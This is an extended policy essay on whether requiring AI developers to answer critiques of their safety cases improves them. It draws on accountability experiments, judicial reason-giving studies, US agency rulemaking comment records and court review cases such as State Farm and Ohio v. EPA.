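People who knew their audience's politics tended to shift their stated views towards the audience's, provided they wrote down their thoughts before giving those views. On a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal, the average view was 4.8 with no audience, 5.5 with a liberal one and 4.4 with a conservative one. A developer that always answers the same reviewer could similarly drift towards what that reviewer is known to like.

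### More thought, and sometimes worse judgement

Complex thinking is not the same as accurate thinking. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked students to predict another student's grade average from the number of hours he studied each week, and told them to guess about 3.0 if they had nothing useful to go on. Some also read irrelevant details, such as how often he played tennis. The experiment had 160 participants, with about 20 behind each of these averages:

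- Students who expected no interview made predictions 0.58 points away from 3.0 on study hours alone, and 0.32 points away once they had also read the irrelevant details.
- Students who expected to explain themselves in an interview went from 0.62 points to 0.11.

The accountable students almost stopped using the one fact that mattered. They worked hard to find meaning in the other details, and one took the cheerfulness of the student being judged as a sign of superficiality. They also made better use of extra evidence when it was relevant, and Tetlock and Boettger report that in an earlier experiment accountability made predictions more accurate and confidence more realistic. Accountability seems to make people use more of the information they have, whether or not it is relevant. A developer answering a critic could likewise discuss ten side issues thoroughly and give too little weight to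 the missing test.

The effect also depends on whether people must defend how they reached a judgement (process accountability) or answer for how things turned out (outcome accountability). *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* lists the harms that earlier studies found under outcome accountability, including less complex thinking and a greater tendency to persist with failing investments. A duty to answer critiques of a safety case is mostly process accountability, which suits a field where the worst outcomes are rare.

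Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that process accountability can turn into a ritual or a façade that deflects awkward questions. They think a moderate amount of outcome accountability can offset this. A developer could add outcome accountability by predicting test scores before running the tests, as METR has asked Anthropic to do more often.

### Judges who had to write first

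Writing reasons before deciding affects trained decision-makers too. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, gave serving Chinese judges a case in which a poor man, rushing his wife to hospital in labour, injured someone with his motorcycle. The law required him to pay more compensation than he could easily afford. Every judge gave both a verdict and written reasons, and only the order differed. Of the judges who gave the verdict first, 14 of 44 (32%) awarded full compensation, compared with 24 of 37 (65%) of those who wrote reasons first. Those who wrote reasons first were also less confident, averaging 56% compared with 69%.

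Whether the second group judged better depends on whether one thinks sympathy should have outweighed the law. Another of Liu's experiments avoids that difficulty by using an irrelevant fact. The judges considered a case in which a woman drove after three robbers and hit their motorcycle, and one of them died. Half of the judges also learned that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken, which had no bearing on whether she acted in self-defence.

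| Procedure | Average sentence with the bribe | Without the bribe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 1.30 years |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 0.34 years |
| Wait at least one minute first | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 0.33 years |

The gap shrank by about three-quarters, but with 145 judges spread over six groups, this reduction was statistically significant only at the 10% level. The pause worked about as well as writing, so much of the benefit may come from having to stop and think.

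Publicity alone had no detectable effect on judges' decisions in an experiment by Liu, who told some of the judges that law students would read and discuss their decisions anonymously. But only 52 judges completed the experiment, and an anonymous classroom discussion puts little pressure on a judge, so a named public answer might still have an effect.

Reasons written after a decision can also hide what influenced it. Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, had 32 US federal judges spend 55 minutes on a real appeal from an international tribunal, slightly altered for the experiment. According to Liu, the judges were more likely to convict an unsympathetic defendant, but in the reasons they wrote afterwards, they discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character. A reader checking those opinions for bias would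 have found none. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, likewise found that Chinese judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify decisions that irrelevant facts had influenced.

### When reasons made no difference

Writing down reasons before deciding does not always reduce partisan bias. *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* (Chen and Libgober, 2023) reports three survey experiments on members of the American public. In the largest, with 4,679 people, support for a highway bill was about 30 percentage points higher when the survey credited the bill to the respondent's own party rather than the other party. Asking people to explain their attitude in a few sentences before they chose left that gap unchanged. Taking them through a simple calculation of costs and benefits cut it to about 19 points.

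Giving reasons had slightly better results elsewhere. It may have made people more sensitive to how many jobs a policy would create, but that result was borderline. It also made people slightly less affected by whether the same outcome was described as a gain or a loss, though the difference was too small to rule out chance.

People who are asked to explain a choice can restate their preference, but doing the calculation made them consider something new. Chen and Libgober quote Lerner and Tetlock's caveat that even the right kind of accountability cannot reduce a bias if paying more attention doesn't bring to mind a new way of solving the problem. A specific critique can supply the missing idea, as when the biologist tells the developer about web search, which the developer might not have thought of no matter how long it spent explaining its score. A duty to answer particular objections should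 therefore reduce bias more than a general duty to explain.

### Officials' decisions and the public's trust

The best evidence from real organisations comes from US government purchasing. In *Empty Reasons?*, Stiglitz (2025) studied a rule that made officials give reasons for awarding certain contracts above a set value without competition. Stiglitz compared contracts that the rule covered with others, before and after it began, and found that the rule substantially increased the chance that officials opened a contract to competition.

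In Stiglitz's study, a duty to give reasons changed what officials did as well as what they wrote. But officials could avoid explaining themselves by holding a competition, so some may have held one only because it was easier. If developers had to give reasons only when they rejected a critique, they would have a similar incentive to accept it, even when the critic was wrong. Stiglitz also found that sophisticated entities had sorted themselves around the threshold, and reported some evidence that officials awarded fewer contracts.

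*Reasoning Dividends*, a chapter of Stiglitz's *The Reasoning State* (2022), examines public trust in decisions, which the evidence above does not measure. It asks how observers regard decisions made with and without a duty to give reasons. According to a review on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the book's experiments suggest that people reason better when an outsider will review their rationale, and that this better reasoning earns more trust.

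Readers may trust a company more just because it answered every critic politely, so a gain in trust should count as a benefit only if the argument or the decision has also improved.

### Before release or after

These experiments support a prediction about timing: an answer due before release should prompt more revision than one due afterwards. Ordinary costs point the same way. Let p be the developer's own estimate of the chance that the critic is right, L the loss it expects from leaving a real flaw in place, and C the cost of fixing it. A developer that weighs only these things will revise when

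p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

Suppose, with invented figures, that L is $20 million. Before release, rerunning the test and removing search costs $2 million, so the developer revises if it thinks the critic has more than a 10% chance of being right. After release, customers depend on search and removing it costs $10 million, so the threshold rises to 50%. A developer that puts the chance at 30% would revise before release but not after.

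Defensive bolstering adds to this by lowering p. A team that has publicly called the assistant safe may persuade itself to lower p from 30% to 20% while drafting the reply. The laboratory evidence supports only this second effect, and it can't be used to estimate how large the drop would be in a company.

A report is still easy to reword after release, so developers who answer critiques that late are likely to change the report more often than the product. Anthropic's revision of its Opus 4.6 report fits this pattern, though the short timetable could explain it equally well.

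Even when an answer is due before release, the developer may have already made up its mind. By the time a critique arrives, the developer has written the claim and its executives may have approved it. The larger benefit may therefore come during the first draft, if the people writing it expect objections they cannot predict. A developer that switched search on because it expected such objections would have nothing to revise later, so a count of revisions would not include the improvement.

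### From one person to a company

In a company, several people share work that a judge or student does alone. Engineers run the test, a safety team writes the argument, lawyers edit it and an executive approves the release. If writing helps mainly by showing the writer gaps in the argument, the executive may never see them. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested an arrangement similar to judges having their clerks write opinions, and found that delegation reinforced the judges' biases.

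Employees also answer to their own managers before any outsider. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from several agencies. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could push them towards information acceptable to the people they answered to. A safety team may not know an outside critic's views, but it usually knows whether its chief executive wants to launch.

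Job insecurity could make this worse. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they faced a sceptical board.

A company has an advantage over a lone author because it can give the critique to an employee who had no part in the original claim. That person has no earlier position to defend, though they still have colleagues to please. It would help more if the executive who approves the release also had to write a short assessment of the critique before seeing the team's draft answer.

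## What agencies must answer in rulemaking, and what changes

US federal agencies have had to answer their critics in writing since the 1970s. Before imposing a rule, such as a limit on asbestos in workplaces, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, accept public comments and explain the final version. This notice-and-comment procedure has left a public record of how organisations respond to objections. An agency has no product to sell, but it may still be reluctant to change a proposal it spent years preparing.

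### From proposal to final rule

Gehrke and Paz (2024), in *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, describe how this works at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA):

1. A working group of scientists, lawyers and other staff drafts the proposal, which takes two or three years for most major rules. The group consults interested parties as it works. After the agency and the White House budget office have checked the draft, the agency publishes it with its technical analyses.
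2. Members of the public usually have 30 to 90 days to send written comments, and the agency may also hold hearings.
3. Staff or contractors group form letters together, split long comments into parts, and match each part to the section of the rule that it would change.
4. The staff responsible for each section decide whether a comment gives them a reason to change it, and draft an answer. The agency's lawyers look for comments whose authors might sue, and check that the answers are well reasoned.
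5. The agency publishes the final rule with a preamble that summarises the significant comments and its answers. It also publishes the answers as a separate document.

An objection can get lost at the third stage. Contractors may know less about the rule than the people who wrote it, so they sometimes misunderstand a comment or attach it to the wrong section. If the biologist in the earlier example had written to an agency about web search, a contractor might have filed the letter under product features, and the scientist defending the 30% score might never have seen it.

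Some agencies do much more than the law requires. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) examines the EPA's rules on testing chemicals, the workplace standards of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and the broadcasting rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). OSHA holds hearings at which interested parties can cross-examine witnesses, and its record for one formaldehyde rule ran to more than 1,400 exhibits and about 30,000 pages. The FCC lets commenters reply to each other in writing. Both methods let opponents expose a weak comment before the agency relies on it.

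### Which comments an agency must answer

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to consider comments and publish a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but not to answer every critic. The duty to answer comes mostly from judges. The Act lets courts overturn a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". According to Wagner and colleagues, judges since the 1970s have interpreted this to require agencies to give reasons for rejecting comments about a rule's factual or legal premises. *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research* (Pierce, 2015) describes it as a duty to respond adequately to all well-supported criticism.

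An agency must answer comments that are legally "significant", meaning that, if true, they would call for a change in the proposed rule. Gehrke and Paz point out that no authoritative definition exists, and that the EPA mostly looks for relevant comments with new data or a specific, reasoned argument. The biologist's objection would pass this test, while a letter saying only that AI companies are untrustworthy would not. The agency makes the first decision about which comments are significant, but it risks a lawsuit if it doesn't answer one that a court would consider significant.

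California imposes a stricter duty on its state agencies. Under the state's Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must summarise each objection or recommendation about a proposed regulation and explain either how it changed the text to accommodate it or why it made no change. The agency may group repetitive comments. A separate state body, the Office of Administrative Law, reviews the record before the regulation can take effect.

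A California agency cannot avoid answering a relevant objection by calling it insignificant. But it also has to spend time on weak objections that a federal agency could ignore, which might leave less time for the strong ones. The studies below all concern federal rules, so they cannot show whether California's stricter duty leads to better regulations.

### An answer that missed the objection

An agency can reply to a comment and still fail to answer it, as the EPA did in the rulemaking behind the US Supreme Court case *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). In 2015 the EPA had tightened its limit on ozone, a pollutant that drifts across state borders. States then had to submit plans that, among other things, stopped them from contributing significantly to other states' ozone problems. In 2022 the EPA said it intended to reject 23 of these plans and proposed a single federal plan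 to replace them.

The EPA decided how much pollution control to require by looking for the point at which further spending would barely improve the air downwind. According to the Court, the EPA assumed that all 23 states would take part. Commenters warned that courts might not let the EPA reject every state's plan. They argued that if some states dropped out, the EPA would have to repeat its analysis, because states differ in their industries and existing pollution controls.

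Invented figures show why this could matter. Suppose a type of filter would cost $400 million across all the states and lower ozone downwind by 0.4 parts per billion, or $10 million for each 0.01 parts per billion. If the states with the dirtiest plants drop out, the filters might cost $100 million in the remaining states and lower ozone by only 0.02 parts per billion, or $50 million for each 0.01. An agency might consider $10 million reasonable but reject $50 million.

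The EPA responded by adding a provision to the final plan so that it would "continue to be implemented as to any remaining jurisdictions" if others dropped out. Court rulings then prevented the EPA from applying the plan to 12 of the 23 states, and those 12 accounted for more than 70% of the emissions the plan was meant to address.

In June 2024, the Court voted 5–4 to pause enforcement against the states and companies that had challenged the plan, because the challengers would probably succeed in showing that the EPA had not reasonably explained it. Commenters had asked whether the same controls would still be cost-effective with fewer states in the plan. The EPA answered only that the controls would still apply. A developer would make the same mistake if it told the biologist that its safety case also covers users with web search, without explaining why.

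The EPA also argued that nobody had raised this objection during the comment period. The Court disagreed. It said that critics don't have to make the identical argument in advance, and that the EPA's own statements showed it had understood the concern. This matters for critics of AI developers too, because outsiders with limited information often can't state an objection in its strongest form the first time.

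Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, thought the alleged error "likely had no impact on the plan" (Howe 2024, *Supreme Court blocks EPA's 'Good Neighbor' air pollution rule*). In December 2024 the EPA published a long supplementary answer, saying that "it would not matter if there were one state or 50 states" because its method would give the same result for any particular state (Reilly 2024, *EPA seeks to buttress smog control plan defense*).

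If the EPA was right, it already had a good reason for its plan but failed to publish it, so the duty to answer improved the explanation but not the plan. But the EPA wrote this answer to defend a plan it had already adopted, and Tetlock's participants thought least critically in that situation. Its willingness to defend the plan is therefore weak evidence that the plan was sound.

Barrett complained that the pause left upwind states free to keep adding to their neighbours' ozone problems for several years. When a court blocks a safety regulation because the agency answered a critique poorly, people lose its protection in the meantime. Blocking an AI release for the same reason would delay a product instead, so the public would bear less of the risk while the developer improved its answer.

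### How often comments change rules

Early studies looked at whole rules and found few large changes. Wagner and colleagues report that in a 1998 study by the political scientist Marissa Golden, comments changed eight of ten rules, but only one change was major. (Other accounts of the study count 11 rules.) For a 2004 study, William West interviewed officials about 42 randomly chosen rules. *When Will They Listen?* (Shapiro 2013) reports that 16 of these rules changed significantly, though not fundamentally, and that it was unclear whether comments were the reason.

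Agencies have good reasons to leave the core of a proposal alone. They have already spent years analyzing it and getting their own offices to agree. As Pierce explains, a court can also overturn a final rule that the proposal did not adequately foreshadow, so an agency that accepts a fundamental objection may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again. AI developers could face a similar problem if they had to answer critiques. If a developer replaced its main argument after a critique, critics would want time to examine the new one, and the developer might keep the old argument to avoid a second round.

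Shapiro looked at individual objections instead of whole rules. He chose 12 federal rules with very large economic effects, completed between 2008 and 2011. They had drawn an average of 1,126 comments. Two assistants read the agencies' published answers and recorded 708 issues. The agencies agreed with the commenters on 42% of them. In about one in 11 of those cases, they still changed nothing, because they thought the proposal already dealt with the concern or because the law did not allow the change.

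| What the commenter wanted | Issues with a clear answer | Agency agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording | 149 | 54% |
| Less regulation | 202 | 41% |
| More regulation | 268 | 35% |

Agencies were significantly more willing to clear up confusion than to change the substance of a rule. But they agreed with 38% of requests for substantive changes, which is evidence against the idea that they ignore comments. It made no detectable difference whether one commenter or several raised an issue.

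This is compatible with the earlier finding that agencies rarely change a rule's core. The rules Shapiro studied averaged 59 issues each, so an agency could agree with commenters on 25 of them and still keep its original approach. Someone grading the rule as a whole might call the result a minor change.

The length of an answer was a poor predictor of whether the agency would change anything. Agencies agreed with only 14% of objections to their legal authority, but when they rejected one they wrote 552 words on average, compared with 207 for other objections. A few very long answers account for the difference. Shapiro suggests that many of these commenters were preparing for a lawsuit, and that the agencies answered with a judge in mind. He also notes that an agency persuaded that its whole rule was illegal would withdraw it, so the objection would not appear in his data on final rules.

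Wagner and colleagues covered 125 rules over a longer period, from the early 1980s to 2009. Law students read the agencies' answers and recorded whether the agency accepted or rejected each comment. The researchers also counted the contacts with outsiders that agencies logged at each stage.

| | EPA chemical testing | OSHA workplace standards | FCC broadcasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 38 | 39 | 48 |
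| Logged contacts before the proposal | 55% | 21% | 9% |
| During the comment stage | 16% | 68% | 38% |
| After it | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| Response to comments | Rejected about twice as many as it accepted | Rejected most on health rules, accepted most on safety rules | Rejected most |
| Direction of changes | 91% weakened the rule | 51% stricter, 42% less strict | Twice as many towards less regulation as towards more |

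The timing figures are only roughly comparable, because the agencies kept different records and OSHA's hearings count as part of its comment stage. The students could identify the direction of only about half of the EPA's changes.

The most useful result for AI is the difference between OSHA's health rules and its safety rules. OSHA rejected most comments on its health rules, which depend on research into toxic substances that its own scientists had already studied closely. On its safety rules, it accepted nearly two comments for every one it rejected. Those rules cover matters such as scaffolding and concrete, which companies and workers often know more about than OSHA's staff. Wagner and colleagues' best explanation is this difference in knowledge, though they did not test it directly.

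An AI developer likewise knows more than outsiders about its own models but may know less than a biologist about laboratory work. If the same pattern holds, the biologist is more likely to change the safety case by explaining what people can do with a search engine than by disputing how the developer trained the model.

In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey used software to compare 954 proposals from 2016 to 2026 with their final versions. He broke each rule into single commands, such as "the operator must inspect the equipment". In the final rules, 32% of the proposed commands survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared and 2,050 appeared in modified form, while about 6,700 new ones were added. Survival ranged from about 19% at the Department of the Interior to 57% at the Treasury.

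These figures suggest far more change than the earlier studies found, but the software matched wording, not meaning, so it could count a rewritten command as one that had disappeared. Even if every new command replaced one that had disappeared, about 7,000 would still be missing. Agencies may have merged some of these into other commands or left them for a later rule. Leahey thinks agencies mostly select from a large set of possible commands instead of editing each one. His data do not include comments, so they cannot show how much of this selection came from outside criticism.

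### Were the changes improvements?

The number of comments an agency accepts shows how responsive it is, but not whether it was right to accept them. Knowing which way a rule changed does not settle that either. When the EPA dropped a chemical test that companies had objected to, it may have spared them pointless work, or it may have lost its only chance to learn that a chemical was toxic. None of these studies asked independent experts to grade the proposal and the final rule without knowing which was which.

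OSHA's rule on concrete and masonry shows what a good change looks like. The agency proposed to let builders attach loads such as scaffolding to a partly finished structure if the project's engineer or architect approved. Expert witnesses testified that neither was likely to take structural loads into account. Wagner and colleagues report that OSHA then required approval from a "person qualified in structural design". By the standards set out earlier, this is a clear improvement, because the criticism corrected the assumption that the engineer or architect would check for the danger, and it led to a safer decision.

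Other changes are harder to judge. The FCC once proposed a model for predicting how well a household could receive television broadcasts, which would help decide who could get certain satellite services. After receiving comments, it cut the model's allowances for obstacles that weaken a signal to a third of their proposed values. The FCC explained that lower values gave correct predictions more often, but the cut also protected broadcasters, who had opposed the model, from losing viewers. Wagner and colleagues describe the cut as a concession to the broadcasters. A reader of the published explanation alone could not tell how much the broadcasters' objections had mattered.

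A developer could make a similar trade over a capability threshold, and its critics would have to test the new threshold themselves. If it proved more accurate, it would be an improvement whatever the developer's motive.

Trying to satisfy everyone can also damage a document. In 1992 a federal appeals court overturned an FCC rule on who could own the rights to television repeats. Richard Posner wrote in the court's opinion that the rule gave the impression of "unprincipled compromises of Rube Goldberg complexity" among competing groups. The FCC had given something to each side without producing a coherent argument for the result. A safety case could have the same flaw if its authors added a qualification for every critic and never checked whether the whole argument was still coherent.

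The clarifications in Shapiro's study were probably improvements, though most were likely small. Clear wording may matter more in a safety framework, because a developer cannot use a threshold to decide when to stop if two readers interpret it differently. Anthropic made this kind of clarification when it explained what it meant by a "doubling" in the pace of AI progress.

### Why it is hard to credit the comments

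Comparing a proposed rule with the final rule can understate the effect of the duty to answer. Suppose an agency's first draft has 20 flaws, and the agency fixes 12 before publishing the proposal because it expects criticism. Commenters then find six of the remaining eight, and the agency fixes three. A researcher comparing the two published versions would count three improvements and conclude that the agency rejected half of the objections, although the duty led to 15 improvements.

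The same comparison can also exaggerate the effect. Suppose the agency adds five requirements it never wanted, so that it can drop them when people complain. The researcher now counts eight changes in response to 11 objections. The agency looks more responsive, but the final rule is the same. Shapiro raises the possibility that agencies do this on prominent rules. A developer could do the same by leaving a few exaggerated claims in a draft and withdrawing them when a reviewer objects.

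Much of the argument also takes place outside the comment period. For its chemical testing rules, the EPA logged an average of 28 contacts per rule before the proposal, eight comments during the comment period and 15 contacts afterwards. It negotiated some of these rules with chemical companies in advance. Pierce reports that officials held 450 meetings with interested parties before they proposed the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from making certain speculative investments. A researcher who compares the proposed and final rules won't see changes that a company won before the proposal. If the company won a change at a meeting after the comment period, the researcher may credit a written comment instead.

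Agencies also change rules for reasons unrelated to comments, such as new data, a court decision in a related case, or the election of a new president. Shapiro found that agencies agreed with commenters on 61% of issues in three rules completed under George W. Bush, but on only 34% in nine rules completed under Barack Obama. With so few rules, the difference may have little to do with either president. Commenters on the Obama-era rules also asked for stricter regulation more often. Wagner and colleagues found no clear difference between administrations in how OSHA responded to comments.

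The evidence on accepted comments also comes largely from the agencies. They decided which comments to discuss, how to describe them and which changes to attribute to commenters. An official who had already decided to delete a requirement might thank a commenter for suggesting it, because this makes the agency look open-minded.

A better study could ask specialists to count the unsupported inferences in both versions of a rule without telling them which came first. It could then compare rules that went through public comment with similar rules that skipped it. When agencies skip the comment stage, it is often because a rule is urgent or uncontroversial, so the two groups would differ in other ways. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which safety cases get a public comment period before release.

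### Theatre or information

Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, compared notice-and-comment to theatre, saying that the agency has made its real decisions elsewhere by the time the public takes part. The studies support this view on large questions. Agencies rarely abandon the approach they proposed, often settle it with interested parties beforehand, and write some of their longest answers to objections they have almost no intention of accepting.

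On smaller questions, agencies seem to learn from comments. In a 2020 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, 49 of 52 agency offices said comments had led to at least some substantive changes. Those offices had an interest in appearing responsive, so OSHA's record on safety rules, where outsiders probably knew more than its staff, is more persuasive. The EPA rejected most industry comments on its testing rules even though no other group opposed those comments, which suggests that it did not simply give in to whoever wrote.

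An AI developer's decision to release a model resembles the core of a proposed rule. The evidence suggests that requiring developers to answer critics after that decision would often improve the details of a safety case but seldom stop the release. A critic who brings a new result, such as a test score with web search switched on, would probably have more influence than one who argues, even correctly, that the whole approach is wrong.

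The FCC often asks for comments before it has taken a position. Only 11.4% of the first notices it published between 1990 and 2007 contained the text of a specific proposal. The rest mostly asked the public what the problem was and how to solve it. In one case about low-power radio stations, the FCC issued six partial rules and four further requests for comment, settling some questions while it gathered evidence on others.

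This fits the laboratory finding that people think more carefully about an unknown audience's objections before they have taken a position. The method's effectiveness is difficult to measure, because without a proposal there is nothing to compare the final rule with. Some critics say open-ended notices favour groups with the money to follow a long process. Wagner and colleagues still think other agencies could adapt parts of the method.

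A developer could copy it by publishing its testing plan and inviting objections before running any tests. The biologist could then point out the missing web search before the developer had a score to defend.

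## What a judge of the answers adds

An agency that answers a comment badly can lose in court, and the officials who write the answers know it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it could record that an answer was inadequate, but nobody could make the company give a better one. Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether judicial review improves agencies' decisions or mostly slows them down.

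### The airbag case

US judges check agencies' reasoning through hard-look review, which the Supreme Court endorsed in the 1983 case *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. In 1977 the Department of Transportation had required new cars to have protection that works without any action by the passenger, and carmakers could choose either airbags or seat belts that close automatically. Officials expected airbags in about 60% of cars, but by 1981 carmakers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99%, mostly a type that people could unhook and leave unhooked. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then cancelled the requirement under a new president, saying it could no longer be confident that the belts would save many lives.

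Insurance companies sued, and NHTSA lost. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to explain why, if detachable belts were the problem, it didn't require airbags instead. Five justices also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly. NHTSA doubted that people would use them any more than ordinary belts. But a passenger has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, while a detachable automatic belt keeps working until somebody unhooks it. NHTSA had applied evidence about one kind of belt to another without accounting for this difference, much as the developer in the earlier example used a score from a test without web search to make a claim about users who have it.

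The Court sent the decision back to NHTSA without ordering it to require airbags. NHTSA could then change its decision or find better reasons for it. In 1984 the department restored the requirement for automatic protection but promised to drop it if enough states passed seat-belt laws that met its conditions. Too few did, so the requirement stayed.

The Regulatory Review's *The Uncertain Future of Hard Look Review* summarises the defects that a court looks for under *State Farm*. The developer's reply to the biologist could have any of them:

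- It relies on an improper consideration, such as the date of a product launch.
- It overlooks an important part of the problem. The developer might defend the 30% score at length and never mention search.
- It contradicts the evidence. The developer might say that search makes no difference when its own trial showed a large rise in the score.
- It is too implausible to believe, even allowing for the developer's expertise.

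Hard-look review is much stricter than the test judges used when Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946. *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (Shapiro and Murphy, 2016) says that a challenger then had to show that no plausible set of facts could support the rule. A lawyer could therefore save a rule by thinking of a justification afterwards. Under hard-look review, the agency must have had an adequate reason when it acted, and reasons it thinks of later do not count. That makes it risky to leave a serious comment unanswered.

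### What a judge without technical training can check

Most judges who review agencies know little about toxicology or engineering. In *Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Bull and Ellig (2017) examined 42 cases in which appeal courts had assessed an agency's economic analysis. They concluded that judges could do this competently. They want Congress to expand this kind of review, so they had some reason to choose flattering examples, but the examples still show how a non-expert can find a real flaw.

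In one case, OSHA had limited workers' average exposure to ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, over long periods. It said a separate limit on short bursts was unnecessary because the long-term limit would reduce those too. The judges reviewed the health studies and accepted OSHA's reading of them, despite the studies' shortcomings. But they sent back the decision on short bursts because OSHA had no evidence that the long-term limit would reduce them.

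In another case, the Department of Energy had assumed its standard for water heaters could cut the heat lost through fittings by 40%. It had not tested a prototype or explained why it couldn't, although one would have been fairly cheap to build. The court said "an important, easily testable hypothesis should not remain untested". A judge could say the same to a developer that had never run its laboratory test with search switched on.

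Judges can also recognise a weak objection. When the government banned radar detectors in commercial trucks, manufacturers objected that it had no evidence that the devices caused more accidents. The judges noticed that the government's estimate depended on studies showing that slower driving makes accidents less severe, not on the number of accidents.

In all three cases the judges asked whether the evidence supported the particular step in dispute. They didn't need to do the science themselves, and the opposing lawyers had already pointed them to the weak step. The same method would work on the biologist's objection. It would work less well on whether a laboratory troubleshooting score predicts who could make a biological weapon, because two experts might disagree about that and each give the judge a coherent explanation.

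Judges also varied widely in how closely they looked. Bull and Ellig report that in many cases the court checked only whether the agency had offered some reasoning or evidence. The closest reviews came under statutes requiring "substantial evidence", although Bull and Ellig caution that they had few such cases. If they are right that vague standards produce uneven review, a law that only required developers to respond "reasonably" to critics would have the same problem.

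### How far judges defer to experts

Courts are especially reluctant to overrule an agency's scientific predictions. *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, also decided in 1983, concerned the licensing of nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed that permanently storing certain nuclear wastes would have no significant effect on the environment, because nothing would escape. A lower court found this arbitrary, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It said the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

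The Court went further for environmental reviews in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved a railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court faulted the board for not studying the extra drilling and refining the railway might lead to, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the decision a "course correction of sorts". The law professor Eric Claeys writes in The Regulatory Review's *Some Doubts About the Duty of Reasoned Decision-Making* that the decision repudiated four or five decades of strict lower-court decisions about environmental reviews.

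In *Thin Rationality Review*, Gersen and Vermeule (2016) argue that *Baltimore Gas* describes the Supreme Court's practice better than *State Farm* does. They counted 64 cases since the Court's 1982 term in which it ruled on whether an agency had acted arbitrarily. The agency lost only five. But the Court chooses its cases, and may choose ones in which a lower court was too strict. Gersen and Vermeule acknowledge this, and add that agencies seem to do somewhat worse in the D.C. Circuit, the appeal court in Washington. Of Bull and Ellig's cases, 37 directly reviewed the analysis behind a rule. Appeal courts rejected every challenge to that analysis in 21 of these and found fault with some part of the decision in the other 16.

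Gersen and Vermeule also think courts should defer this much. Agencies are short of time and information, so they may have good reason to act without comparing every option. Experts also have what Gersen and Vermeule call tacit expertise, which they can't easily explain to an outsider. An agency that must convince a generalist judge might have to replace its real reason with a worse one that is easier to explain. Gersen and Vermeule would therefore ask only that an agency act for reasons, which could include that finding out more would take too long.

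A safety case has to convince other people, so a reason that nobody can explain should not count for much, even though a safety engineer may well have a sound sense of what a model can do that no test captures. Lack of time is a better excuse if the developer acts on it. A developer that had no time to test with search gives the biologist a good answer if it says it therefore switched search off, but not if it says it thinks search makes no difference.

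Safety cases consist largely of predictions about new technology. If a regulator approved one and a critic sued, a judge following *Baltimore Gas* would probably defer to the regulator on most technical questions. A judge would have less reason to defer to a developer. Courts defer to an agency partly because Congress gave it the decision, whereas a developer has the expertise but no such authority, and it earns money from the release.

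### What agencies do after losing

When a court remands a rule, the agency reconsiders it and can reach the same result again. Glicksman and Hammond (2017), in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, suspect that agencies have almost as much freedom after a remand as they had at first, unless the court gives specific orders. A lot depends on whether the court also vacates (cancels) the rule or leaves it in force while the agency repairs it.

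In 2015, for example, the Supreme Court held that the EPA should have considered costs before deciding to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants. A lower court left the rule in force, and the EPA justified it again within months, using cost data it already had.

Two findings about remands seem to conflict. In 1990 the legal scholars Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott reported that challengers who won a remand eventually obtained major changes about 40% of the time. Almost three decades later, Nou's *Census symposium* cited a study in which agencies could pursue the same policy after about 80% of remands. Nou does not name the study, but the description fits Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* (2000), which asked whether courts were stopping agencies from achieving their goals and concluded that the effect might be less severe than critics claimed.

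The two figures cover different groups of cases. Schuck and Elliott included all kinds of decisions that appeal courts review directly, such as rulings about one worker or one company. The 80% figure covers only rules that a court had found arbitrary. A court often sends such a rule back because the agency explained it badly, and a better explanation can fix that. But if a court finds that a decision breaks a statute, the agency usually has to change the decision.

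The two results can both be true. Suppose, hypothetically, that 70 of 100 remands concern individual decisions and 30 concern arbitrary rules. If half of the individual decisions and a fifth of the rules end in a major change, the total is 35 + 6, or 41% of remands, even though agencies kept their policy in 80% of the rules.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. If an agency keeps its overall policy but changes the provision a challenger cared about, one researcher could count that as the same policy and another as a major change.

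Neither percentage measures whether the agency's reasons improved. Bull and Ellig followed up cases in which a court had criticised an agency's analysis, and found that the results ranged from new experiments to almost nothing.

| Rule and year of the ruling | What the court found missing | What the agency did next |
|---|---|---|
| Ethylene oxide at work, 1986 | Evidence that the long-term limit would control short bursts | OSHA collected data at workplaces and concluded that a short-term limit would significantly reduce risk |
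| Nuclear waste sites, 1987 | A good reason to protect neighbours for only 1,000 years | The EPA extended the period to 10,000 years |
| Burning car batteries, 1992 | Any option between a full ban and no rule | The EPA tested an incinerator, found that the lead stayed in the ash, and again chose no ban |
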